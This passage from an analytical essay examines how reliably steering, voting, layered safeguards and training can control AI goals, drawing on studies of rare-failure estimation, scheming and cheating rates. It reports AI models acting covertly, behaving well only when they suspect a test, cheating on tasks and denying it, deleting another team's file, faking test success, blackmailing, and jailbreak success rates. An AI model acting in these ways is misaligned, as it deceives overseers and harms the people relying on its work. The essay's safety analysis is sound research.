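Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, study an even harder version of the problem, which they call low-probability estimation. The task is to estimate how often a model's output has some property when the inputs come from a known distribution. Plain sampling is useless for very rare outputs, because you can't tell a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰ if the sample contains no cases.

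One of their approaches, importance sampling, searches for inputs that cause the rare output, then adjusts the estimate because those inputs are overrepresented in the tests. For example, a trigger phrase might appear in one ordinary input in a million. If testers choose inputs so that half contain the phrase, those inputs are 500,000 times too common, so each gets a weight of 1/500,000. If the model misbehaves whenever it sees the phrase, half of the tests fail, and the estimate is 0.5 × 1/500,000, or one in a million. A few hundred tests can then produce an estimate that would otherwise take millions, but only if the search finds the trigger.

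The other approach fits a distribution to the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs and calculates how much of that distribution would produce the output. On small transformers, importance sampling did better than this approach, and both did better than plain sampling.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) addresses the same problem for probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹. Its method breaks one small probability into a product of larger ones. If one input in ten reaches the first level of risk, one in ten of those reaches the second, and so on for six levels, then one input in a million reaches the last. Testers never have to estimate a probability smaller than one in ten. The paper also introduces a way of scoring estimates that accounts for the difference in harm between missed failures and false alarms.

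Both lines of work concern whether a model will output one particular token. Deceiving a supervisor during a long task involves many tokens, and nobody can write down the exact distribution of situations an agent will meet. So, for now, these methods are more useful for checking a narrow behaviour, such as whether an edited model ever selects a forbidden command, than for bounding the chance that its old goal returns.

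### What engineering standards require

Engineers in other fields set numerical limits. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, has four safety integrity levels. The table below gives the range of failure rates at each level for a system that acts only on demand, such as an emergency shutdown. The last column applies the 3/*n* rule to the upper end of each range.

| Safety integrity level | Dangerous failures per demand | Clean trials needed |
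|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% to 10% | about 30 |
| 2 | 0.1% to 1% | about 300 |
| 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | about 3,000 |
| 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | about 30,000 |

For systems that operate continuously, the bands run from 1 dangerous failure in 100,000 hours at the weakest end of level 1 to 1 in a billion hours at the strictest end of level 4. The required level depends on how much the system has to reduce the risk, so the standard has no single threshold either.

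If cheating counted as a dangerous failure, GPT-OSS-20B's 4.0% rate would fall within level 1, the weakest. That comparison is generous, because the rate comes from particular test tasks and the standard also sets many requirements for how engineers design and check a system.

A standard can set a reliability target without anyone being able to demonstrate that a system meets it. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* explains that IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing, most strongly for level 4, but also contains a warning that very high reliability is extremely difficult to show this way. According to Littlewood and Strigini, the aviation target of one catastrophic failure in a billion flying hours excluded software faults. Littlewood concludes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that only relatively modest claims of reliability can be scientifically justified.

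For decades, safety engineers have dealt with this gap by keeping critical software simple, changing it slowly and surrounding it with other protections. Developers of frontier AI can add protections more easily than they can keep their systems simple or change them slowly.

### How AI developers decide what to release

AI developers' safety frameworks mostly set their limits in words rather than numbers. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a model with a "High" level of a dangerous capability until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. For a "Critical" level, the requirement also applies during development. An internal group recommends safeguards, and OpenAI's leaders accept or reject them, with a board committee overseeing the process. AI Lab Watch complained that one of OpenAI's criteria for misaligned models had no stated level of assurance.

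*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the evaluator METR, found that xAI and Magic relied heavily on quantitative benchmarks, unlike most other developers. A benchmark limit is easy to check, but a pass mark on a fixed set of questions doesn't limit failures in use. Setting that limit would also require knowing the number of uses and the harm per failure.

The law is more precise about harm than about probability. California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk partly by the size of the harm, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident. The risk must also be "foreseeable and material", but the definition gives no figure for its probability. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI leaves developers to set their own criteria for acceptable risk. OpenAI addresses its legal obligations in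 its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is separate from its *Preparedness Framework*, and the two may define catastrophic risk differently.

*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, August 2026) reported that OpenAI was revising its safety framework after its Astra model came close to a critical threshold for cyberattack capability. New monitoring added about 20% to computing costs, which gives some idea of what a developer will pay for safeguards outside the model.

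The clearest recent decision based on a model's behaviour came on 28 September 2026, when OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said OpenAI withheld the model because it showed high levels of deception and went beyond what people had asked of it without checking back. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) adds that the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, which tested whether it stayed within its authorised scope and whether it reported its actions accurately.

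Comparing a model's failure rate with its predecessor's is much easier than putting an upper limit on the rate of a rare failure. With about 2,300 runs of each model, testers have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a 1% and a 2% failure rate at the usual 5% significance level. Developers can easily do that many runs, and they can use the comparison to stop a model that is getting worse if the failures are common enough to detect.

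However, "no worse than the last model" is a weak standard when use is growing. If two models both fail on 1 in 10,000 actions, but the second takes ten times as many actions, it will cause ten times as many failures. If people also trust it with more serious decisions, the harm per failure rises too. The second model should then be held to a lower failure rate, but under this standard it passes with the same rate as the first.

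On the day it shelved the model, OpenAI also published guidelines for documenting the safety of training runs. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes safety cases as something to aspire to. A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument about risk, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI acknowledges that it is hard to make these arguments as rigorous for AI as in those fields, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

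Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, approves of OpenAI's decision but argues that a private company should not be the one to make it. The formula for the tolerable failure rate gives this argument some support. Tests can help estimate *p*, and engineers can estimate *c*, but *T* is the amount of harm people are willing to accept, and many of those who would be harmed have no say in a company's release decisions.

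## Can unreliable interventions be combined into reliable control?

A developer whose edit fails too often can run the model several times and take a vote, or add other safeguards. Both methods help only if the failures don't coincide. The developer can also monitor the model and correct it, but only if they can detect when it is going wrong.

### Voting

Suppose an edited model gives the wanted answer with probability 0.9 on every run, independently. If a developer runs it five times and takes the majority answer, the chance that the majority is right is

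0.9⁵ + 5 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1 + 10 × 0.9³ × 0.1² = 0.991

If the edit instead always works on 90% of inputs and always fails on the rest, all five runs on a given input have the same outcome, so the success rate stays at 90%.

Voting can also make things worse. Suppose the edit always works on five out of six inputs but works only 40% of the time on the sixth, so its average is still 90%. On the difficult inputs, a majority vote over five attempts is right only 32% of the time, and the overall success rate falls to 88.6%. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports this effect when small models answer hard science questions. If a model's most likely answer is wrong, taking more samples makes the vote more likely to return that answer. The paper tested two warning signs that take little compute, agreement between samples and the model's uncertainty about its tokens, but neither showed which questions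 were unsuitable for voting.

Between full independence and full agreement, extra runs have diminishing value. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), a study of competition mathematics, uses a standard formula for the number of independent votes that *N* attempts are worth:

effective votes = *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the average correlation between the errors of two attempts. If ρ is 0.3, eight attempts are equivalent to 2.6 independent votes, and adding more attempts can't raise that number above 3.3. Trying to lower the correlation by giving each attempt a different problem-solving strategy didn't help.

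Using different models may not help either. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) polled 15 models, and those that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The majority answer was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%. Agreement may also be weaker evidence when models reason before they answer. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, found that turning on a model's reasoning mode made its wrong answers match more often. Voting works well when wrong answers differ from one another, and *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) cites a gain of 17.9 percentage points on school mathematics problems.

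All of this evidence comes from questions with a right answer. Outvoting a run that has already deleted a file doesn't restore the file, so the vote has to be on proposed actions, before the agent carries any out. The proposals also have to be comparable, since two sensible but different plans would split the vote.

Requiring unanimity makes more sense than requiring a majority when an action is irreversible. If each of five independent runs wrongly proposes deleting a file with probability 0.1, all five do so only once in 100,000 cases. When deletion is the right action and each run proposes it with probability 0.9, the agent gets permission only 59% of the time and must otherwise stop or ask. Interrupting the agent that often is reasonable for protecting a database, but not for sorting email. Unanimity gives no protection on an input where the edit always fails, because all five runs then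 propose the same mistake.

### Layers that fail together

Suppose two safeguards each fail with probability *p*, and harm occurs only if both fail. If ρ is the correlation between their failures, the probability of harm is

*p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*)

| Correlation | Each fails 10% of the time | Each fails 0.1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 0.1 | 1.9% | about 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | about 1 in 2,000 |
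| 1 | 10% | 1 in 1,000 |

A correlation of 0.1 roughly doubles the risk for the weak safeguards but multiplies it by about 100 for the strong ones. Independence therefore matters more as the safeguards get better.

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) makes the same point with ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail at once in one of 10 billion cases if their failures are independent, and in 10% of cases if their failures are perfectly correlated. Dung and Mai then judged which of seven general problems would defeat each of seven real techniques. Training on human feedback, training on AI feedback and using a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model shared almost all their weaknesses. All three adjust the same kind of pretrained network and depend on judging an answer being easier than producing one.

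By contrast, Dung and Mai considered representation engineering, the family of methods that includes steering, vulnerable to models that learn to deceive early in training and to training that generalises in dangerous ways, but not to the other five problems. This seems generous, because their argument assumes that the method finds the internal mechanisms that drive a behaviour, whereas several of the probes discussed earlier predicted a behaviour without driving it. Dung and Mai describe their analysis as exploratory.

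Software provides more direct evidence. Knight and Leveson ran a classic experiment on whether separately written programs fail independently. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a replication with 48 programs written by five AI coding agents, using 23 models and three programming languages. The programs still had substantial failures in common, so two safeguards bought from different companies may still fail together.

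Interventions built from the same data may fail in the same situations. For example, if a developer uses one set of examples to make both a steering vector and a probe that monitors the result, and the set contains no jailbreaks, both may fail under a jailbreak.

If the edit and the monitor use the same representation, the edit can also mislead the monitor. Suppose a probe reads the first of two activations while the behaviour depends on the second. Adding the vector (3, 0) changes the probe's reading from "unsafe" to "safe" but leaves the behaviour unchanged. Even when the edit doesn't directly change what the probe reads, steering may make the probe unreliable. If steered states lie outside what prompts can produce, as *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* argues, a probe trained on ordinary activations has to classify states unlike any in its training data. A separate monitor that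 sees only the agent's actions avoids this problem, though it may share other weaknesses with the edit.

Developers can test whether two safeguards' failures are correlated by running both on the same cases and counting how often both fail. If each fails 10% of the time, 300 cases should produce about 3 joint failures if the failures are independent and 16 or 17 if their correlation is 0.5. If each fails 0.1% of the time and the correlation is 0.1, developers would need about 30,000 cases to expect 3 joint failures.

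### Measuring before intervening

Feedback lets a controller intervene only when necessary, but its benefit depends on how informative the measurements are.

Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026), in *Human Interventions as Labels*, tested a version of this on agents that ask needless questions. For example, a user tells the agent to ship the draft addressed to Sam, and the agent asks which draft, although there is only one. Qwen2.5-3B asked a needless question on 84% of clear requests, and gemma-2-2b on 90%.

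The researchers trained one probe to detect whether a request was ambiguous and another to detect whether the model was about to ask a question. Their gate triggered an edit only when the first probe indicated a clear request and the second predicted a question. The edit moved the activations along a chosen direction once, at the last token of the prompt.

The researchers repeated the experiment on Qwen three times, with 200 new requests each time. Failures fell from 91, 86 and 95 to 24, 17 and 16, and the model still asked nearly all the questions it should have asked. An instruction not to ask unnecessary questions increased the number of times a simulated supervisor had to step in, from 67, 65 and 72 to 80, 66 and 82.

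On Gemma, Zavattari and colleagues compared two directions behind the same gate. One came from the probe for coming questions, and the other, a "style" direction, was computed from the difference between telling the model always to ask and telling it never to ask. The style direction reduced the supervisor's workload by 89%, compared with 63% for the probe's direction, though the exact gap is uncertain because the comparison comes from a single repetition. On Qwen, the style direction had no useful effect. The researchers conclude that the selectivity came from the gate, which picks out the same moments whichever direction is used, and that the best direction has to be found separately for each model.

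Steering activations along the ambiguity probe's direction towards "clear" stopped at most 1 of 74 needless questions on Qwen and none of 76 on Gemma. But the probe was valuable in the gate, which depends on accurate information about when to act. Information that a model represents but doesn't use can therefore still help to control it.

The gate also caused the agent to wrongly act without asking more often, on 11, 8 and 9 of about 100 ambiguous requests, up from 8, 6 and 5. Acting on a wrong guess can do more damage than asking a needless question, and Zavattari and colleagues warn that someone could craft a request that fools the ambiguity probe, so that the gate makes the agent act when it should ask.

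Feedback can also determine which parts of a response to steer. Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026), in *Right Token, Right Time*, built a controller called CLABS that measures how far each token's activations point in the wanted direction and makes steering more likely when recent tokens have fallen short. When the aim was to make text fearful or sad, steering about half the tokens this way achieved around 90% of the effect of steering them all. CLABS also kept the text more natural in a test with a vector against toxic language. Steering every token raised perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts the text, from 23.0 to 41.2, while steering half the tokens with CLABS raised it only to 23.9.

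A probe may detect bad behaviour in the text too late to prevent it. Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering*, therefore trained probes to forecast what a model would do later in its response. The probes identified the more likely outcome with 64% to 91% accuracy, depending on the model and behaviour. Probes trained only on finished answers, which are the usual source of steering vectors, forecast much less accurately.

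The method has the model write several possible next sentences and keeps the one with the best forecast, without editing any activations. It reduced one DeepSeek model's preference for immediate rewards from 46% of responses to 5%, with little loss of quality. But Qwen3-14B still followed instructions planted in its input 73% of the time, down from 79%.

Selection can succeed where voting fails because it can pick a good sentence that appears in only one of five samples. But the model has to produce that sentence at least once. Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, encountered this problem with a model that turns camera images and instructions into robot movements. They wanted the robot to keep its lifts below one height or above another. Even when they picked the best of 100 candidate movements at a time, the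 robot met either height limit in under 10% of runs.

The feedback can also come from a second model. In *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems*, Shen, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained one to supervise an agent that answers questions by searching. They wanted to counter goal drift, in which a temporary subgoal displaces the overall task. For example, an agent may keep searching for information about a film after it has found the actress it needed. After each step, the supervisor quickly decides whether to intervene. It reasons at length and writes guidance only if it decides to intervene.

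The trained supervisor intervened an average of 0.93 times per task and raised the agent's average score from 42.7 to 49.4 out of 100. The untrained supervisor added only 1.84 points. In a system of five cooperating agents, the trained supervisor raised the score by 4 to 5 points. The untrained one lowered it by 1 point, or by 7 when it had to intervene at every handoff. Poor supervision can therefore be worse than none, as with the controller that acted on an unreliable sensor.

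Timing seems to matter too. Training the same model to plan the task in advance added about 3 points, and training it to check the final answer added about 2. However, the supervisor was a stronger model than the agent, so some of the gain may come from better ideas about the question rather than from restoring a lost goal.

### What steering guarantees cover

Some steering methods come with mathematical guarantees. Cheng and Amo Alonso (2024), in *LiSeCo*, reserve the word "control" for methods that enforce a limit in this way. Their method trains a probe *w* at each chosen layer to estimate a property such as toxicity, and the user sets the highest allowed reading, *c*. When the reading *w* · *h* is above *c*, the method makes the smallest change to the activations *h* that brings it back:

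new *h* = *h* + ((*c* − *w* · *h*) / |*w*|²) × *w*

Suppose *w* is (2, 1), *h* is (1.5, 1) and the limit is 2. The reading is 4, so the method adds (−0.8, −0.4). The new activations are (0.7, 0.6), and the reading is exactly 2.

The theorem guarantees that the probe's reading stays within the limit, but not that the text is non-toxic. Cheng and Amo Alonso treat the effect on the text as a hypothesis to test, and note that guaranteeing it would require rigid assumptions. Their probes were about 90% accurate for toxicity and 80% for sentiment. If a probe misses a toxic passage, its reading is already within the limit, so the method does nothing and the guarantee still holds.

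Buurmeijer and colleagues used the same formula on their robot model. The formula puts the probe's reading in the target range every time, but the robot did not always behave as intended. It held a wine bottle by its base in only 73% of simulated runs, up from 28%, and a real robot held a mug by its handle in 74%, up from 14%. In two further tests of 50 runs each, the robot always picked the safe object, such as a banana instead of a metal fork for a blender. A robot that succeeds in all 50 runs could still have a failure rate of about 6%, and the researchers state that their method does not guarantee safety.

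*BarrierSteer* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) uses a tool from robotics called a control barrier function. The method trains a network to give positive scores to activations that look safe, then limits how fast the score can fall. If the score can fall by at most half at each step, a score of 4 can drop to 2, then 1, then 0.5, but never below zero. The method substantially reduced the success of jailbreaks across four families of models. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that its guarantee depends on the score capturing the intended kind of safety. The score may not do so, because the training data label every token of an unsafe response as unsafe, including any harmless opening words.

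Other guarantees apply to simplified models of the network. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* offers guarantees of robustness for a model of how activations change from layer to layer. Eshraghi and colleagues prove that CLABS is stable if steering shifts its alignment reading in a simple linear way. Even then, the average reading generally settles some distance from the target:

remaining gap = *D* / (1 − φ + *gk*)

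Here φ is how much of the reading carries over to the next token, *g* is the effect of steering one token, and *k* is the strength of the feedback. *D* is (1 − φ) times the gap that would remain without feedback. If φ is 0.5, *g* is 1 and the gap without feedback is 1, then *D* is 0.5, and feedback of strength 0.5 reduces the gap to 0.5. Stronger feedback narrows it further, but the proof of stability covers only a limited range of strengths.

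A guarantee is more useful when it covers something closer to the harm. In the robot experiments, directly limiting the commanded movements worked well for keeping lifts within the height limits, although the minimum height needed a 4 cm safety margin. A payment system that rejects every transfer above $1,000 limits the size of each transfer whatever the agent's goal is. Developers can set such a limit only if they can specify the harmful action in advance, which is easy for a large transfer and much harder for a misleading report.

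## Does training fix a goal more firmly than steering?

Developers rely mainly on training when nobody can specify the harmful action in advance. Training changes the model's weights, but it works by shifting probabilities, as steering does, so it doesn't necessarily fix a goal more firmly. The same five questions apply: how far the probabilities move, where they end up, across what circumstances, what else changes, and how long the change lasts.

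### How training reshapes a distribution

In supervised fine-tuning, developers give a model example responses and adjust its weights to make those responses more probable. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, a person or program scores them, and the adjustment favours the ones with high scores. Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the original model. The policy that best balances reward against this penalty is

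new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / τ)

where a larger τ means a stronger penalty.

If honest answers earn a reward of 1, dishonest ones earn 0, and τ is 0.2, training multiplies the odds of honesty by e⁵, or about 148. This lowers a 10% rate of dishonesty on a prompt to 0.075%, but a 99% rate only to 40%. The log odds move by 5 in both cases, just as the toy steering vector moved every score by the same amount. No response that was possible before becomes impossible. Real training only approximates this formula, because adjusting the weights for one prompt also changes the responses to others.

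A low failure rate doesn't show that training has replaced a model's goal, because developers can also achieve a low rate by choosing among several responses, which leaves the model unchanged. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) compares this kind of selection with the best trade-off any method could achieve between reward and distance from the original model. Selection came close to that limit on a safety dataset and a summarisation dataset.

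Rewards also depend only on what the scorer can see. A model that aims to be honest and a model that aims to pass inspection earn the same reward as long as inspection catches every lie. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) describes training as selecting for whatever passes the test, which can include a model that behaves well only when monitored.

### Training against covert behaviour

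In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, tried to train versions of o3 and o4-mini to avoid covert behaviour, which means secretly withholding or distorting information that matters to the task. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* describes how the researchers taught the models to read and reason about a set of anti-scheming rules before acting. They then tested the models in 26 set-ups covering more than 180 environments, which, according to the technology news site The Decoder, went well beyond the training situations.

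| Model | Covert actions before | Covert actions after | Change in log odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 13% | 0.4% | −3.6 |
| o4-mini | 8.7% | 0.3% | −3.5 |

The largest steering effect on cheating described earlier, in Qwen3.6-27B, was a change of −3.9 in log odds, so training did not shift the log odds more than steering can. But the steering result came from a single programming task, while the training result held on average across a wide range of tests. Training also started from a much lower baseline rate, which is why the rate was 0.4% after training and 39% after steering.

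A few serious failures remained, so learning to reason about a rule evidently did not guarantee following it. In some runs the models correctly cited the anti-scheming rules in their reasoning and acted covertly anyway. In others they misquoted the rules to justify what they did, or claimed that they had to deceive someone to reach a stated goal.

The models also often speculated that they were being tested. Suppose training had not changed o3's disposition, so that it still acted covertly in 13% of the runs it took to be real, but never in runs it recognised as tests. It would then have to recognise about 97% of the tests to score 0.4%. A lower recognition rate could still explain part of the drop. Recognition could also have distorted the figures from before training. The title of *Sycophancy Towards Researchers* suggests that a model may misbehave in a test because it thinks the researchers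 want it to, which would make the improvement look larger than it was.

*Training Natural Schemers*, a follow-up from October 2026, reports that reinforcement learning can amplify behaviour that depends on oversight. The paper studies a model built to show such behaviour and measures how often its reasoning mentions being tested. On one benchmark, a judge found these mentions in at most 1% of the model's episodes, both before and after reinforcement learning, compared with 6% to 23% for the base model and a control model. A model's behaviour can therefore depend on oversight even when its reasoning hardly ever mentions a test.

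### How often current models still cheat

Later models have had more training against misbehaviour, and they still misbehave. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported that all five frontier models it had tested on cybersecurity tasks cheated. Most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). The share of runs with a cheating attempt ranged from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4 (茄子, 2026, *最新安全评估报告*, in Chinese). The institute thinks these rates depend largely on the training techniques developers use, including alignment training, and not just on how capable a model is.

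The broadest current comparison is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI safety. It covers 20 models and reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8%, and Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives 62.8% for the worst model, Gemini 3.8 Flash. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. For example, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and did not report it.

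The scenarios span 11 environments, so a gap as wide as that between 0.8% and 62.8% is good evidence that the two models behave differently. Smaller gaps are weaker evidence because the scores are uncertain. Claude Opus 5.5's score of 4.1%, for example, has a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%.

The scores are much weaker evidence about goals. A model with an average cheating rate of 0.8% can still cheat in 20% of runs of one scenario. The same average could come from a model that cheats whenever it can't do a task honestly, if it can do 99.2% of the tasks. Such a model would have kept the goal of passing by any means, and it would cheat more often on harder tasks. Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that they stay out of training data, but outsiders therefore can't check whether the scenarios would distinguish a model with an honest goal from one that behaves well because it suspects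 a test. A ranking of different models also doesn't show how far training moved any one of them.

Other studies show how much the rate depends on circumstances:

- *Reward Hacking Benchmark* found no exploits by Claude Sonnet 4.5. Yet an early version of that model blackmailed an executive in 22% of runs in Anthropic's email scenarios.
- Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. Stern instructions not to cheat cut the rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but increased it in four models. Some of the remaining cheating also shifted from searching the web for solutions to probing the test's own infrastructure.
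- Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real coding sessions. Severe evasion of monitoring occurred in about 2% of them, and so did severe misrepresentation of success. One agent deleted a test that it had failed to convert and then reported the tests as converted.

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments on six frontier models. Agents that rarely cheated alone did so 94% of the time after seeing a teammate cheat and have the result accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Testing agents only in isolation would have shown a low rate of cheating and missed a disposition that one message could bring out.

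### A theorem about behaviour that training leaves possible

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved that under certain assumptions this kind of weakness is unavoidable. They treat a language model as a mixture of two sources of text, one badly behaved and one well behaved:

*P* = α*P*₋ + (1 − α)*P*₊

Here α is the weight of the bad source before anyone enters a prompt. Every sentence has a behaviour score from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good), and the bad source averages at most γ, a negative number, whatever the prompt. The two sources must also be distinguishable. For each further sentence the bad source writes, the log of the ratio between its probability under the bad source and its probability under the good one must exceed β on average.

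The theorem states that, for any small ε, some prompt brings the whole model's average score below γ + ε. The prompt needs no more than this number of sentences:

(1/β) × (ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4)

The proof works like someone updating a guess about who wrote a text. Each sentence in the style of the bad source multiplies the odds in its favour by about e^β. If α is one in a billion and β is 5, the weight of the bad source grows as follows:

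| Sentences in the prompt | Weight of the bad source |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0000001% |
| 3 | 0.3% |
| 4 | 33% |
| 5 | 99% |

Training that makes the bad source another billion times less likely would lengthen the prompt an attacker needs by only about four sentences. Selecting the best of 1,000 responses would add one or two. A system prompt that encourages good behaviour helps more, because the attacker's text must grow in proportion to the system prompt's length. In a conversation, the model's own well-behaved replies also increase the amount of text the attacker needs.

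Wolf and colleagues conjecture that training may even make the bad source easier to call up. In their experiments with Llama 2, β was about five times as large in the chat model as in the model before alignment training. If training lowered α from one in a thousand to one in a billion but raised β from 1 to 5, then with ε = 0.1 the prompt length guaranteed to work would shrink from about 11 sentences to 5.

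### How far the assumptions hold

The theorem requires a bad source, similar to a hidden character, that has a fixed weight and keeps behaving badly throughout a long text. People sometimes leave out this condition and summarise the theorem as "any behaviour with non-zero probability can be triggered". That summary is wrong for a model that writes a bad sentence once in every thousand, at random and regardless of what came before, because no prompt makes its bad sentences more likely.

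Any model can be written as a mixture, so that part of the assumption always holds. Experiments are needed to test whether real models contain two sources that stay distinct. Nobody can extract the bad source from a model, so Wolf and colleagues used a copy of Llama 2 13B chat, fine-tuned to behave badly, as a stand-in. Prompts written by this copy made the original chat model behave badly after about three sentences, close to the prediction. This supports the theory for one family of older models and a couple of behaviours, such as agreeableness.

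The theorem also covers only the next sentence a model writes, so it doesn't show that a prompt could keep an agent on a harmful course through a long task. It assumes that nobody edits the model's activations while it runs. It also leaves out safeguards that developers can add, such as limiting the length of inputs, filtering them, or banning users who keep attacking.

Attacks on current models still succeed, though not easily. In Gray Swan's public competition in November 2026, 157,308 of 5.7 million attempts succeeded, or 2.8%. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% against GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, and only 1,179 of the 4,508 participants broke any model. Even at 0.3%, an attacker whose attempts were independent would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts. These results agree with the theorem's conclusion but don't test its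 assumptions, because an attack can work for other reasons.

### Do trained dispositions survive more training?

Developers usually keep training a model after making it safe. In the idealised formula, later training that rewards dishonesty as strongly as earlier training rewarded honesty returns every probability to its starting value. Later training can also undo good behaviour unintentionally. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* describes a model that was fine-tuned to cheat on tasks where cheating did little harm, and then cheated far more often on tasks where the harm was serious. When narrow training of this kind makes a model behave badly much more widely, researchers call it emergent misalignment. Faisal reports that Anthropic found a similar spread in August 2026, from cheating learned in training to more serious misbehaviour.

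Persona vectors can help protect a trait during further training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that developers do this by adding the vector for the *unwanted* trait while they fine-tune. Suppose a model's activation for flattery is 1, and the new training data would push it to 3. If developers add 2 along the flattery vector throughout training, the activation is already 3, so training doesn't push the weights further in that direction. When developers remove the vector, the activation returns to 1. The method requires a vector for the right trait, so it can't protect against a change that nobody anticipated.

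If training has already produced the trait, subtracting the vector leaves the altered weights in place, so the trait can return when the steering stops. Retraining on good examples changes the weights, but it may only make the bad behaviour rarer. On Wolf and colleagues' account, if retraining cut a bad source's share from 30% to one in a million and β stayed at 5, an attacker would need only two or three extra sentences to bring the behaviour back.

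### Training and steering compared

Training's effects carry over to a wider range of situations than steering's. The anti-scheming training reduced covert behaviour in many situations it had not covered, whereas simple steering vectors often shift behaviour the wrong way on a large minority of inputs. But bad habits learned in training can also spread to new situations, as they did in the fine-tuned model that cheated.

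Neither steering nor training reliably changes only the behavior it targets. Steering vectors meant to reduce needless refusals also made models easier to jailbreak. Training against scheming could have made models refuse too much, so the researchers added examples to prevent it. Training may also teach a model to avoid detection. Digital Watch's *Researchers for OpenAI and Apollo find scheming behaviour in frontier AI models* relays the teams' warning that some training practices could make models' reasoning less transparent, hiding misalignment instead of removing it.

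Steering is easier to reverse than training, since developers only have to stop adding the vector. They can reverse training by going back to an earlier copy of the weights, but they lose everything the model has learned since. If the weights are public, anyone can retrain the model to behave badly.

Steering is also easier to check than training, because a researcher can run the same input with and without the vector. Researchers can compare a model before and after training, but millions of weights may have changed, and the model may have become better at recognising the comparison as a test. Steering can help with the second problem. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers* describes work in which suppressing activations related to test awareness increased misbehaviour, which suggests that models had been behaving well partly because they recognised the tests. Researchers would still need the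 usual comparison with random vectors to rule out general damage to the model.

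## Can a goal edit that works only some of the time serve oversight or correction?

How reliable a goal edit has to be depends on its purpose. Subtracting the "going badly" vector more than halved Qwen3.6-27B's cheating on one task, while subtracting a random vector made no difference. The edit would be a poor safeguard because so much cheating remained, but its effect is good evidence about why the model cheats.

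| Use | What it demands |
|---|---|
| Evidence about what drives a model | A larger effect than random edits of the same size produce |
| Testing a model in another disposition | An edit that changes that disposition without damaging the model's reasoning |
| Temporary reduction of risk | Less total harm than without the edit, counting the inputs on which it backfires |
| Correction on which safety depends | A change that reaches the right goal, holds wherever failure would be serious, and lasts |

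### Finding out what drives a model

Suppose an agent cheats in 10% of runs, and in 15% when researchers add a vector. With about 700 runs in each condition, they have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. It doesn't matter that the vector leaves the outcome of most runs unchanged, as long as random vectors have a smaller effect.

Editing a model's activations can change its behaviour even if those activations have little effect when left unedited. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* (2025) describes a way to check. During training, four features with labels such as "fake or suspicious content" had become more active in scenarios that tempt the model to misbehave. Suppressing some features of this kind made it misbehave more. The researchers then sampled ten unedited responses to each of 100 scenarios from an earlier version of the model and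 excluded those that mentioned a possible test. The features' activity only weakly predicted which of the remaining responses were misaligned. The features probably affect the model's ordinary behaviour, but most of the variation between runs must come from something else.

### Testing a model that suspects a test

A model may behave well only because it recognises that it is being tested. To check, researchers can subtract a vector that represents "this is a test" and see whether the model's behaviour gets worse. The edit doesn't have to work every time, because misbehaviour in a few runs can reveal a disposition that ordinary tests missed.

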